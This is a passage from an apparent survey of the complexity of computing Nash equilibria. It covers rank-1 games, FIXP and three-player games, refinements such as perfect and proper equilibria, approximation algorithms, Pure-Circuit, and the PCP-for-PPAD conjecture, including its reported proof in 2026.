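A guarantee that the equilibrium is unique doesn't seem to make it easier to find. Chen and colleagues asked whether a reduction could match End-of-Line solutions one to one with equilibria. Ghosh, Goldberg and Hollender found such a reduction in 2026, as did Kontogiannis and colleagues independently a little later. Such a reduction turns a graph with a single line into a game with a single equilibrium, and finding that equilibrium means finding the far end of the line.

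In a graphical game where every player has two actions and at most two neighbours, an algorithm by Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. With three neighbours the problem is PPAD-complete, because the gates fit into such a graph. In anonymous games, each player cares only about how many others choose each action. Daskalakis and colleagues listed the complexity of finding an equilibrium in these games as open in 2009. Chen, Durfee and Orfanou later proved that the problem is PPAD-complete with seven actions per player, if the error must be exponentially small.

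Two-player games do become easier if they are close enough to zero-sum. Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald proposed measuring this by the rank of the matrix $A + B$. Zero-sum games have rank 0. The game of the two friends has rank 2, since its payoffs add up to

$$A + B = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

In a game of rank 1, the two payoffs in row $i$ and column $j$ add up to a product $a_i b_j$. In 2011 Bharat Adsul, Jugal Garg, Ruta Mehta and Milind Sohoni showed how to find an equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time. Suppose we knew the average $\xi = \sum_i x_i a_i$ in some equilibrium. Against the row player's mixed strategy $x$, the column player earns

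$$-\sum_i x_i A_{ij} + \xi\, b_j$$

from column $j$. This is exactly what the column player would earn in the zero-sum game in which the row player's payoffs are $A_{ij} - \xi b_j$. The row player's incentives are also the same in both games, because the extra term depends only on the column. Linear programming therefore finds an equilibrium for any guess of $\xi$.

We still have to find a guess that agrees with the resulting $x$. If we guess the smallest $a_i$, the average $\sum_i x_i a_i$ can't be below the guess, and if we guess the largest, it can't be above. We repeatedly halve the interval between the two, each time keeping the half in which the average crosses the guess. Once the interval is short enough, we can find the exact answer by solving linear equations.

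This method does not extend far, because Mehta proved in 2014 that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard again for games of rank 3 or more. The proof did not cover rank 2. However, Kannan and Theobald had already found a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for every fixed rank. Games of fixed rank are therefore hard only when exponentially high precision is required, whereas general two-player games remain hard even when an error of $1/n$ is allowed.

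## Exact equilibria and refinements, 2007 to 2026

The PPAD-completeness theorem covers exact equilibria in two-player games but only approximate ones in games with three or more players, because exact equilibria in those games may involve irrational probabilities.

### Why three players are different

Suppose three players sit around a table, with player 2 to the left of player 1 and player 3 to the left of player 2. Each can join a venture or stay out. Staying out earns 0. Joining earns 1 if the left neighbour stays out, −1 if only the left neighbour also joins, and −3 if all three join. If players 1, 2 and 3 join with probabilities $p$, $q$ and $r$, player 1's expected payoff from joining is $1 - 2q - 2qr$.

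If player 1 stayed out for certain, player 3 would join, so player 2 would stay out, and player 1 would then do better to join. By symmetry, nobody stays out for certain. Nobody joins for certain either, because the person to that player's right would then stay out for certain. All three must therefore be indifferent, which means that

$$2q(1+r) = 2r(1+p) = 2p(1+q) = 1.$$

Let $p$ be the largest of the three (otherwise we renumber the players). The equation $q(1+r) = p(1+q)$ rearranges to $q - p = q(p - r)$. The left side is at most 0 and the right side is at least 0, so both are 0 and all three probabilities are equal. Then $2p^2 + 2p = 1$, and the game's only equilibrium has $p = (\sqrt{3}-1)/2 \approx 0.366$.

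The square root comes from the product $qr$. With two players, an action's expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so some equilibrium is always rational. With three players, the expected payoff contains products of the other two players' probabilities.

Equilibrium probabilities can involve numbers much more complicated than $\sqrt{3}$. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) cites a theorem of Bubelis that any real root of any polynomial in one variable can appear, after rescaling, as a probability in an equilibrium of some three-player game. Some of these numbers have no formula in terms of square roots, cube roots or higher roots.

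### Almost an equilibrium, or near one

We compute $\pi$ by finding a fraction within some small distance $\delta$ of it. Similarly, we can compute an equilibrium by finding fractions that all lie within $\delta$ of the probabilities in some true equilibrium. We call these fractions a $\delta$-near equilibrium. This differs from an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

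To see how different, consider the function

$$F(x) = x - x^{2^n}$$

on the numbers from 0 to 1. We can compute it with $n$ squarings and one subtraction, and its only fixed point is 0. When $n = 10$, it moves the point $1/2$ by $2^{-1024}$, which is less than $10^{-308}$. The point hardly moves at all, and yet it is half the width of the interval away from the only fixed point.

Games can do the same. If the helper $w$ in the addition gate from the PPAD-completeness proof earns 1 from action 0 only when $a$ and $b$ both play 1, then by the same argument as before, the output is the product $p_a p_b$. A chain of $n$ such gates, each multiplying a number by a copy of itself, can start from $1/2$ and end with a player who plays 1 with probability $2^{-2^n}$. Suppose one more player earns nothing from action 0 and earns 1 from action 1 whenever the player at the end of the chain plays 1. In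 equilibrium, this last player always chooses action 1. Switching to action 0 lowers that player's expected payoff by only $2^{-2^n}$ and affects nobody else, so the result is still an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 2^{-2^n}$, even though the last player now plays 1 with probability 0 instead of 1.

Etessami and Yannakakis proved that in a three-player game, an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium can be at distance almost 1 from the game's only equilibrium, even when $\varepsilon$ is doubly exponentially small. For any one game, a small enough $\varepsilon$ guarantees that every $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium is close to an exact one, but writing that $\varepsilon$ down may take exponentially many digits. With two players, polynomially many digits are always enough.

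The right notion depends on the purpose. If players won't deviate for a tiny gain, an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium is a reasonable prediction in its own right. For other fixed-point problems, such as computing the probability that a randomly branching population dies out, a point that the function almost fixes is useful only if it is near the true solution.

### FIXP

Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP in a 2007 conference paper to measure how hard it is to compute exact fixed points. An input describes a circuit that adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and takes maxima and minima, with fractions as constants. The circuit maps a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides) to itself, and the task is to find a fixed point, which Brouwer's theorem guarantees exists. Because solutions are real numbers, which a computer can't process exactly, reductions may only rescale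 and shift individual coordinates of a solution.

Nash's map from 1951 fits this definition, but another map shows more clearly what changes with the third player. If a player uses action $i$ with probability $x_i$ and the action earns $v_i$ against the other players, let the new probability be

$$x_i' = \max(x_i + v_i - t,\ 0),$$

where $t$ is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. At a fixed point, every action in use earns exactly $t$ and no unused action earns more than $t$, so the fixed points are exactly the equilibria. A circuit can find $t$ by sorting the numbers $x_i + v_i$, which takes only maxima and minima, and then doing a little arithmetic with constants.

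With two players, $v_i$ is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the circuit never has to multiply two variables. The map is then piecewise linear, with finitely many pieces, and finding a fixed point on a given piece means solving linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that the fixed-point problems for circuits that only add, take maxima and multiply by constants make up exactly the class PPAD. With three players, $v_i$ contains products of variables, and they proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium is FIXP-complete. Any fixed-point problem that a circuit with such products can express therefore translates into a three-player game.

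FIXP depends little on the choice of operations. Addition, multiplication and maxima are enough to define the whole class, and adding square roots or cube roots does not enlarge it. Shimizu (2026) showed in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* that the function $1/(1+x)$ can replace multiplication, and used this to prove that finding exact equilibria is FIXP-complete in three auction models.

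Etessami and Yannakakis also defined FIXP$_a$, whose problems require only a point within $\delta$ of a fixed point, so that they could compare FIXP with problems whose solutions can be written down. Finding a strategy profile within $\delta$ of an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for this class.

### Comparing sums of square roots

Is $\sqrt{999999} + \sqrt{1000001}$ at most 2000? It is, but only by about $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$. In general, given whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and $k$, we can ask whether

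$$\sqrt{d_1} + \dots + \sqrt{d_n} \le k.$$

Algorithms that compare the lengths of routes in the plane have to compare sums of square roots. We can compute each root to as many digits as we like, but nobody has shown that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to settle the comparison. Researchers have been asking since the 1970s whether the problem is even in NP. *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (2026) reports that it was still open in November 2026 whether the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

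Etessami and Yannakakis reduced this problem to three-player games. Each game in the reduction has a single equilibrium, in which a certain action has probability either 0 or very close to 1, depending on the answer to the square-root problem. Knowing that probability to within 0.49 is therefore enough to solve the problem. If every game had a $\delta$-near equilibrium with a short, checkable proof that it is one, the square-root problem would be in NP. Nobody knows how to supply such proofs, which is why FIXP$_a$, unlike PPAD, is not known to lie inside TFNP.

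Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is easy once we know which actions the players use in it. With three players, the problem is still as hard as comparing sums of square roots, even if we know that the equilibrium is unique and uses every action.

In 2010 the best known upper bound for approximating fixed points in FIXP was PSPACE, and it improved in autumn 2026. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg 2026) presents a proof, almost entirely written by ChatGPT, that places ∃ℝ (deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution) in the counting hierarchy, which lies inside PSPACE. Problems in this hierarchy involve deciding whether most candidate witnesses pass a test, where the test may itself contain such questions, nested to a fixed depth. OpenAI released a similar proof on October 6, with a weaker bound on the depth.

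It follows that finding a $\delta$-near equilibrium of a game needs no more than the counting hierarchy. We can ask whether some equilibrium has its first probability below $1/2$, keep a half of the interval that contains one, and continue in this way through all the probabilities until the remaining box has side $\delta$. Each of these questions is in ∃ℝ.

### Perfect, proper and quasi-strict equilibria

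Many games have equilibria that no economist would expect to see. Refinements are solution concepts that discard some of them. We first consider only the four cells in the upper left of this game.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **Centre** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **Bottom** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Centre and Middle form a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still gets 0. But if there is any chance that the column player plays Left by mistake, the row player should choose Top.

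Reinhard Selten built such slips into his 1975 definition of perfect equilibrium. An $\varepsilon$-perfect equilibrium gives every action positive probability, and gives an action probability greater than $\varepsilon$ only if that action is a best reply. A *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium is a limit of $\varepsilon$-perfect equilibria as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. In the small game, the only such equilibrium is (Top, Left).

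In the full game, however, Centre and Middle form a perfect equilibrium. If the column player slips to Left and to Right equally often, the row player does better with Centre, which loses 7 instead of 9 against Right. Equal frequencies are an odd assumption, because slipping to Right lowers the column player's payoff by about 7 and slipping to Left hardly lowers it. Roger Myerson's *proper* equilibrium of 1978 therefore also requires that an action earning less than another be played with at most $\varepsilon$ times the other's probability. Slips to Right are then much rarer than slips to Left, so Top is better than Centre, and this refinement excludes the equilibrium again.

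John Harsanyi defined *quasi-strict* equilibrium in 1973 without using slips, as a Nash equilibrium in which players use all of their best replies with positive probability. Centre and Middle fail this test in the small game because Top is also a best reply to Middle.

For games that come as full payoff tables, the complexity of each concept is now mostly settled:

| Equilibrium | Finding one, two players | Finding one, three or more | Checking one |
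|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | PPAD-complete | FIXP$_a$-complete | Easy |
| Perfect | PPAD-complete | FIXP$_a$-complete | Easy for two players, NP-hard for three |
| Proper | PPAD-complete | FIXP$_a$-complete | NP-hard even for two players |
| Quasi-strict | PPAD-complete | May not exist | Easy |

*The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) shows that approximating a perfect equilibrium is in FIXP$_a$ by making a small change to the map above. It replaces the 0 in the maximum with $\varepsilon$, so that every action keeps at least that much probability and the fixed points are $\varepsilon$-perfect equilibria. The paper then proves that an $\varepsilon$-perfect equilibrium is within $\delta$ of a perfect one if $\varepsilon$ is doubly exponentially small. Such a number is far too long to write out, but a circuit can produce it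 by repeated squaring, the same trick that makes almost-fixed points misleading. Perfect equilibria are therefore no harder to approximate than Nash equilibria.

### Hard to check, but no harder to find

Miltersen (2008), in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*, gives a proof of about a page that checking whether an equilibrium is trembling hand perfect is NP-hard. The proof reduces from a problem about three-player games. Given a game and a number $r$, it is NP-hard to decide whether players 2 and 3, randomizing independently, can hold player 1's payoff below $r$, even with a promise that the lowest payoff they can enforce isn't exactly $r$.

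Miltersen gives each player an extra action, staying out. Players 2 and 3 earn 0 whatever happens. Player 1 earns $r$ if anyone stays out, and the payoff from the original game otherwise. All three staying out is a Nash equilibrium. Whether it is perfect depends on what happens when players 2 and 3 both slip. If they can hold player 1 below $r$, we let them slip mostly in that way, and staying out is player 1's best reply. If they can't, then whatever slips they make, player 1 has a reply that earns more than $r$, so staying out is never a best reply. A fast test for perfection would therefore decide whether players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 below $r$.

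Unless P = NP, finding a perfect equilibrium of a three-player game falls outside TFNP, where solutions must be checkable in polynomial time. The equilibrium in Miltersen's proof is pure, so irrational probabilities are not the cause.

It may seem strange that proper equilibria of two-player games are hard to check when finding one is in PPAD. The explanation is that the checker has to deal with whatever equilibrium somebody hands over, while the solver can choose one and also keeps the solution to End-of-Line that led to it, which is easy to check. Megiddo's argument works with that solution as the proof, so finding a proper equilibrium of a two-player game is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP. (For this to make sense, the definition of PPAD must not require that solutions of every problem in the class be easy to check. Some papers do require it.)

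Henk Norde proved in 1999 that every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, but his complicated limit argument didn't place the problem of finding one in PPAD. Hansen and Nie (2026), in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, gave a simpler proof that does. One obstacle was that a limit of quasi-strict equilibria need not be quasi-strict, whereas a limit of fixed points of a continuous map is always a fixed point, so no such map has exactly these equilibria as its fixed points. They instead used a map from whose fixed points a quasi-strict equilibrium is easy to recover. Games with three or more players may have no quasi-strict equilibrium, and Hansen and Nie proved that deciding whether one exists is ∃ℝ-complete, even in zero-sum games.

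### Proper equilibria without a payoff table

Refinements matter most in games with several moves, where a player may have to respond to another player's mistake. The natural description of such a game is a tree of moves, called the extensive form. A pure strategy specifies a choice for every situation the player might face, so a player with $d$ separate yes-or-no decisions has $2^d$ pure strategies. The usual way to compute a proper equilibrium is to rank all of a player's pure strategies by payoff and give the $i$-th a probability proportional to $\varepsilon^i$, which is infeasible when the number of strategies is exponential.

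In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that using this method to find the probability that the player says yes to one decision is as hard as counting the solutions of a knapsack problem, because it requires counting the strategies that do better than every strategy with that yes. The method is therefore unlikely to have a shortcut.

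They avoid this problem by ranking decisions instead of strategies. Suppose that each yes lowers the player's payoff. We order the $d$ decisions from the least harmful mistake to the most harmful, and let the player say yes to the $i$-th with probability $\varepsilon^i$. That takes $d$ numbers instead of $2^d$. Zhang and colleagues proved that some distribution over all $2^d$ strategies gives each yes this same probability and also meets Myerson's condition, for a larger value of $\varepsilon$. This works because we can move probability between strategies without changing the probability of each yes, for example by taking equal amounts from "yes only to 1" and "yes only to 2" and adding them to "yes to both" and "no to both".

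For general trees, they rank each sequence of a player's own moves by the best payoff still possible with it. Finding a proper equilibrium of an extensive-form game is therefore PPAD-complete for two players and FIXP$_a$-complete for more, as it is for games given by payoff tables. Miltersen and Sørensen raised the question in 2008, when they solved the zero-sum case.

The method fails for polytope games, a wider class in which each player's strategies form a polytope defined by linear constraints and the pure strategies are its corners. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding a proper equilibrium in these games is NP-hard, even when there are two players, they always receive the same payoff, and one of them has only two actions.

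The proof starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. Player 1's best corners give a payoff of about 1. Corners that correspond to equal splits, if there are any, give about 0, a special corner gives about $-1/2$, and all others give about $-1$ or less. In a proper equilibrium, player 1 slips to an equal split far more often than to the special corner. If no equal split exists, player 1 slips most often to the special corner. Player 2's payoffs depend very slightly on which case holds, just enough that player 2 plays 1 in every proper equilibrium if the numbers can be split equally and 0 in every one if they can't. Player 2's action in a proper equilibrium therefore gives the answer to an NP-complete problem.

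Megiddo's argument doesn't rule this out, because nobody has a short proof that an equilibrium of such a game is proper. If the problem were in PPAD, NP would equal coNP. If it were in FIXP, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, though the proof may contain real numbers. Either would be very surprising. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the first natural class of games in which a refinement is harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

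## Approximate Nash equilibria, 2003 to 2026

The hardness results for two-player games so far apply only when the allowed error shrinks as the game grows. If we instead fix the error, say at 1% of the payoff range, and let only the number of actions grow, a fast algorithm would be almost as useful as one for exact equilibria, because few real players would bother to deviate for such a small gain. Fixing the error makes the two-player problem easier, but probably not solvable in polynomial time for every fixed error.

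In this section, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A player's regret is the most they could gain by deviating, so in an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium every regret is at most $\varepsilon$.

### Sampling from an equilibrium

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved that every two-player game with $n$ actions per player has an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only $O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)$ actions.

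To prove it, take an exact equilibrium $(x,y)$. Draw $k$ actions at random from $x$, allowing repetitions, and let $X$ be the mixed strategy that plays each draw with probability $1/k$. Form $Y$ from $y$ in the same way.

The payoff of a given row against $Y$ is the average of $k$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, and its expectation is the row's payoff against $y$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}$. The same holds for each column against $X$. There are $2n$ rows and columns, so the probability that at least one of them is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most

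$$4n\,e^{-k\varepsilon^2/2}, \qquad \text{which is below 1 when } k > \frac{2\ln(4n)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For such a $k$, some outcome of the draws keeps the payoff of every row and column within $\varepsilon/2$ of its original value. Let $v$ be the row player's payoff in the exact equilibrium. Every row in the support of $X$ is a best reply to $y$, so it earns at least $v - \varepsilon/2$ against $Y$, and no row earns more than $v + \varepsilon/2$. The row player's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, and by the same argument so is the column player's.

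We don't know $(x,y)$, but we can try every possible $Y$, and there are at most $n^k$ of them. For each $Y$, the conditions on both players' regrets are linear in the row player's strategy, so linear programming finds a suitable strategy if there is one. The search takes time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$, which is quasi-polynomial when $\varepsilon$ is fixed.

For a game with 1,000 actions per player and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound on $k$ is 1,659, which is uninformative because no strategy can use more than 1,000 actions. The bound drops below $n$ only when $n$ reaches about 1,800, or about 280,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 1,000 actions, $k = 67$, which leaves more than $10^{107}$ choices for $Y$. That is far fewer than the $10^{301}$ sets of actions that a player could use, but still too many to search.

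### Errors within reach of polynomial time

For $\varepsilon = 1/2$ we don't need to search at all. In 2006 Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou gave an algorithm that reads one row of $B$ and one column of $A$:

1. Choose any row $i$.
2. Find a column $j$ that is a best reply to $i$.
3. Find a row $i'$ that is a best reply to $j$.
4. Let the column player play $j$, and let the row player play $i$ and $i'$ with probability $1/2$ each.

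The row player's regret is $\tfrac12(A_{i'j} - A_{ij})$, which is at most $1/2$. By switching to some other column $j'$, the column player would gain

$$\tfrac12(B_{ij'} - B_{ij}) + \tfrac12(B_{i'j'} - B_{i'j}).$$

The part for row $i$ is at most 0, because $j$ is a best reply to $i$, and the part for row $i'$ is at most $1/2$.

We can try this on the game with three rows and two columns from the Lemke–Howson example. If we start with row 2, the best reply is column 2, and the best reply to that is row 3. The row player then earns 5.5 out of a possible 6, and the column player earns 2 out of a possible 2.5. Payoffs in this game range from 0 to 6, so after rescaling the error is only $1/12$.

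Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi showed in 2007 that no algorithm can guarantee an error below $1/2$ with so few actions. They used games in which one player gets 1 and the other gets 0. If a coin toss decides the winner of each cell, then with positive probability every small set of columns has a row that beats all of them, and every small set of rows has a column that does the same. With 1,000 actions per player, this works for sets of up to five. At least one player earns no more than $1/2$ on average, and if the opponent uses five actions or fewer, that player can gain at least $1/2$ by switching to an action that always wins. An error below $1/2$ therefore requires at least one player to use six or more actions. This number grows like $\log n$, so the sampling bound is close to the best possible.

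Algorithms with smaller errors use linear programming to find their starting strategies, which may involve many actions. In 2007, Hartwig Bosse, Jaroslaw Byrka and Markakis gave one that first solves the zero-sum game in which the row player's payoffs are $A - B$. It keeps the resulting pair $(x^*, y^*)$ if both players' regrets in the original game are small.

Otherwise, suppose the row player has the larger regret, $g$, and let $r$ be a best reply to $y^*$. Switching from $x^*$ to $r$ raises the row player's payoff by $g$. Since $x^*$ is optimal in the zero-sum game, the switch cannot raise the difference between the two payoffs, so the column player's payoff also rises by at least $g$. At $(r, y^*)$ the row player has no regret, and the column player earns at least $g$ and so has regret at most $1-g$.

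We now let the column player move a share $\delta$ of the probability from $y^*$ to a best reply to $r$. The row player's regret becomes at most $\delta$, and the column player's falls to at most $(1-\delta)(1-g)$. Choosing $\delta$ to make these two bounds equal gives

$$\delta = \frac{1-g}{2-g}.$$

This bound gets smaller as $g$ grows, and the original pair is better when $g$ is small. The worst case occurs when $g = (1-g)/(2-g)$, which gives an error of $(3-\sqrt5)/2 \approx 0.382$.

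Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis then reached 0.3393 by a different method. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts both strategies in the direction that most reduces the larger of the two regrets, which it finds by linear programming. When no direction reduces it, either the regrets are already small enough or the solution of the last linear program supplies replies to mix in. Deng and colleagues list the improvements since then. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis refined the method in 2023 to achieve any error above $1/3$ in polynomial time, and Li and Li reached any error above 0.30954 in 2026. In both results, the polynomial depends on how close the error is to the threshold.

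These guarantees allow a player to put some probability on very bad actions, as the row player may do with row $i$ in the algorithm for $1/2$. Under the stricter definition, players may use only actions within $\varepsilon$ of the best. In 2022, Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis published the best polynomial-time guarantee then known for two players under that definition, with $\varepsilon$ just above $1/2$.

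The guarantees get worse with more players. Hémon, de Rougemont and Santha showed in 2008 how to turn an algorithm with error $\alpha$ for some number of players into one with error $1/(2-\alpha)$ for one more player. Li, Li and Deng have a three-player algorithm with error just above $1/2$. Applying the conversion repeatedly gives errors just above $2/3$ for four players and $3/4$ for five. The error approaches 1 as players are added, and any choice of strategies achieves an error of 1.

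### Pure-Circuit and games with many players

The quasi-polynomial algorithm makes it unlikely that finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete for a fixed error. If it were, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm. This argument does not apply to games with many players and short descriptions, because the algorithm would have to try combinations of strategies for all players at once.

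In 2015, Rubinstein proved that satisfying every gate of a generalized circuit is PPAD-complete even with a constant error. This result has consequences for polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. It implies that for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-hard, even if every player has two actions and at most three neighbours. The theorem does not specify $\varepsilon$, so it does not establish whether the problem is hard with an error of 1%.

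Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and Themistoklis Melissourgos introduced Pure-Circuit in 2022 to get explicit constants. Each of its variables is 0, 1 or $\bot$, which stands for anything that is not a clear bit. Every variable is the output of exactly one gate, and cycles are allowed.

| Gate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| $v = \text{NOT}(u)$ | If $u$ is 0 or 1, then $v$ is the opposite bit |
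| $w = \text{OR}(u,v)$ | $w$ is 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0 |
| $(v,w) = \text{PURIFY}(u)$ | If $u$ is 0 or 1, both outputs equal $u$; if $u$ is $\bot$, at least one output is 0 or 1 |

In all other cases the output can be any of the three values. Without PURIFY, the problem would be trivial, because setting every variable to $\bot$ would satisfy every gate.

For example, let $(v,w) = \text{PURIFY}(u)$, $t = \text{OR}(v,w)$ and $u = \text{NOT}(t)$. If $u$ were 0, then $v$, $w$ and $t$ would be 0 too, and $u$ would have to be 1. Similarly, if $u$ were 1, it would have to be 0. So $u$ and $t$ are both $\bot$. Then neither $v$ nor $w$ is 1, and they are not both 0. PURIFY does not allow both to be $\bot$, so one is 0 and the other is $\bot$.

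Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding a solution to Pure-Circuit is PPAD-complete. A reduction from Pure-Circuit to games only has to build its three gates, which need to work only when their inputs are clear bits. This avoids the arithmetic and averaging that earlier proofs used to handle unreliable comparisons, so the reductions can tolerate much larger errors.

For graphical games with two actions per player, the resulting bound is exact. If everyone plays both actions with probability $1/2$, each player's regret is half the difference between the expected payoffs of their two actions, so it is at most $1/2$. Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant $\varepsilon < 1/2$, and for every constant $\varepsilon < 1$ under the stricter definition.

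The exact error threshold for generalized circuits took longer to find. Pure-Circuit gave hardness for errors below $1/10$, while an error of $1/2$ is trivial because we can set every variable to $1/2$. In October 2026, *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant error below $1/6$ and solvable in polynomial time for every constant error of at least $1/6$.

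The threshold depends on how much error the simulated gates can tolerate. For example, we can build a NOT gate for input $x$ from a node $q$ fixed at 1, a subtraction gate that computes $t = q - x$, and a comparison gate that outputs 1 if $x < t$. If $x$ represents 0, then $x \le \varepsilon$. Errors in $q$ and in the subtraction can lower $t$ to $1 - 3\varepsilon$, so $t$ exceeds $x$ by at least $1 - 4\varepsilon$. A comparison gate is reliable only if its inputs differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so the NOT gate requires $\varepsilon < 1/5$. PURIFY takes twelve gates and requires $\varepsilon < 1/6$.

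At $\varepsilon = 1/6$, their algorithm starts with every variable undetermined and gradually narrows down the output of each gate. It never undoes a step, so it stops after polynomially many steps, with every variable set to $1/6$, $1/3$, $1/2$ or $5/6$.

### The exponential time hypothesis for PPAD

For two players, researchers looked for evidence that no algorithm is much faster than the quasi-polynomial one. PPAD-hardness alone can't provide this, because it gives no lower bound on the time that problems in PPAD need. In 2015 Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein therefore proposed ETH for PPAD, the hypothesis that End-of-Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ on circuits of size $n$. The tilde hides logarithmic factors, so the hypothesis requires only time $2^{n/(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$.

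The reduction from this hypothesis starts with a polymatrix game on a bipartite graph with $m$ players on each side, where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. In the new game, two representatives play, one for each side. In the earlier reduction, each representative chose a single node. If one node played badly, its representative's payoff fell by only about $1/m$, so the reduction needed a very small $\varepsilon$.

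Now each representative chooses a block of about $\sqrt m$ nodes and an action for every node in the block. The graph has at most $3m$ edges, and each edge joins the two chosen blocks with probability about $1/m$. On average, a constant number of edges therefore join the blocks, so the payoffs no longer shrink as $m$ grows. This technique is called birthday repetition because two random groups of about $\sqrt m$ nodes out of $m$ are likely to overlap, much as two people in a fairly small crowd are likely to share a birthday.

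Each representative has about $N = 2^{\sqrt m}$ actions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, so $m$ is about $(\log N)^2$. If the original game takes time $2^m$, then the new one takes time

$$2^{(\log N)^2} = N^{\log N},$$

which matches the sampling algorithm for a fixed $\varepsilon$.

A representative's regret is an average over many blocks, so even if it is at most $\varepsilon$, a small constant fraction of the nodes can behave arbitrarily badly. We therefore need a game in which it is hard to find strategies that give even *most* of the players small regret.

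### PCP-for-PPAD

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that such games exist, and stated the conjecture in terms of circuits. In $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-GCircuit, the input is a generalized circuit and a solution only has to satisfy a fraction $1-\delta$ of the gates to within $\varepsilon$. The conjecture is that for some constants $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$, there is a quasilinear reduction from End-of-Line to this problem, which turns an End-of-Line instance with circuits of size $n$ into a generalized circuit of size $n$ times a power of $\log n$.

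The conjecture's name comes from the PCP theorem of the early 1990s, which implies that it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies all but a small constant fraction of a formula's clauses, even if the formula is satisfiable. A weaker form of the conjecture, which says that $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-GCircuit is PPAD-hard, allows reductions of any polynomial size. That is enough for many hardness results, but not for the bound on two-player games. If the reduction produced $m = n^2$ gates, ETH for PPAD would only give a lower bound of $2^{\sqrt m}$ on the time for the circuit, and therefore about $N$ for the game, less than the time needed to read the payoffs.

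The proof of the PCP theorem doesn't carry over directly to total problems. Its verifier checks for an error-correcting encoding of a satisfying assignment and rejects anything far from every valid codeword. A total problem always has a solution, so a verifier has nothing to reject.

In 2016 Rubinstein avoided this problem for Brouwer functions. In an earlier construction by Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis, the function moves all points far from the embedded lines in the same default direction. Rubinstein encoded positions with an error-correcting code, so that a point with a small fraction of wrong coordinates can still be decoded correctly. The function uses the default direction at points too far from any codeword to decode.

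Although this did not prove the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, Rubinstein used it to show, assuming only ETH for PPAD, that for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game takes time $N^{(\log N)^{1-o(1)}}$. If the hypothesis is true, the sampling algorithm of 2003 is therefore close to the best possible for small enough constants.

*A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD* (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026) proves the conjecture in its original, quasilinear form. It gives constants $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$ and a quasilinear reduction from End-of-Line to $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-GCircuit. OpenAI released the paper on October 6, 2026, as one of several hundred mathematical papers by an unreleased model.

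About 45% of the 722 papers in that release come with code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired fourteen others (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Some researchers still state the conjecture as an assumption when they use it, as in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026).

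Once PCP-for-PPAD is proved, several results that assumed it hold without that assumption. One is that, in polymatrix games with two actions and three neighbours per player, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies under which all but a small constant fraction of the players have small regret. Others concern markets and correlated play.

The conjecture has several equivalent forms. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that it is equivalent to a version that uses Pure-Circuit instead of generalized circuits and requires each variable to be the input of exactly one gate. If a positive $\delta$ exists for one form, then one exists for every form, but the largest possible $\delta$ can differ between them.

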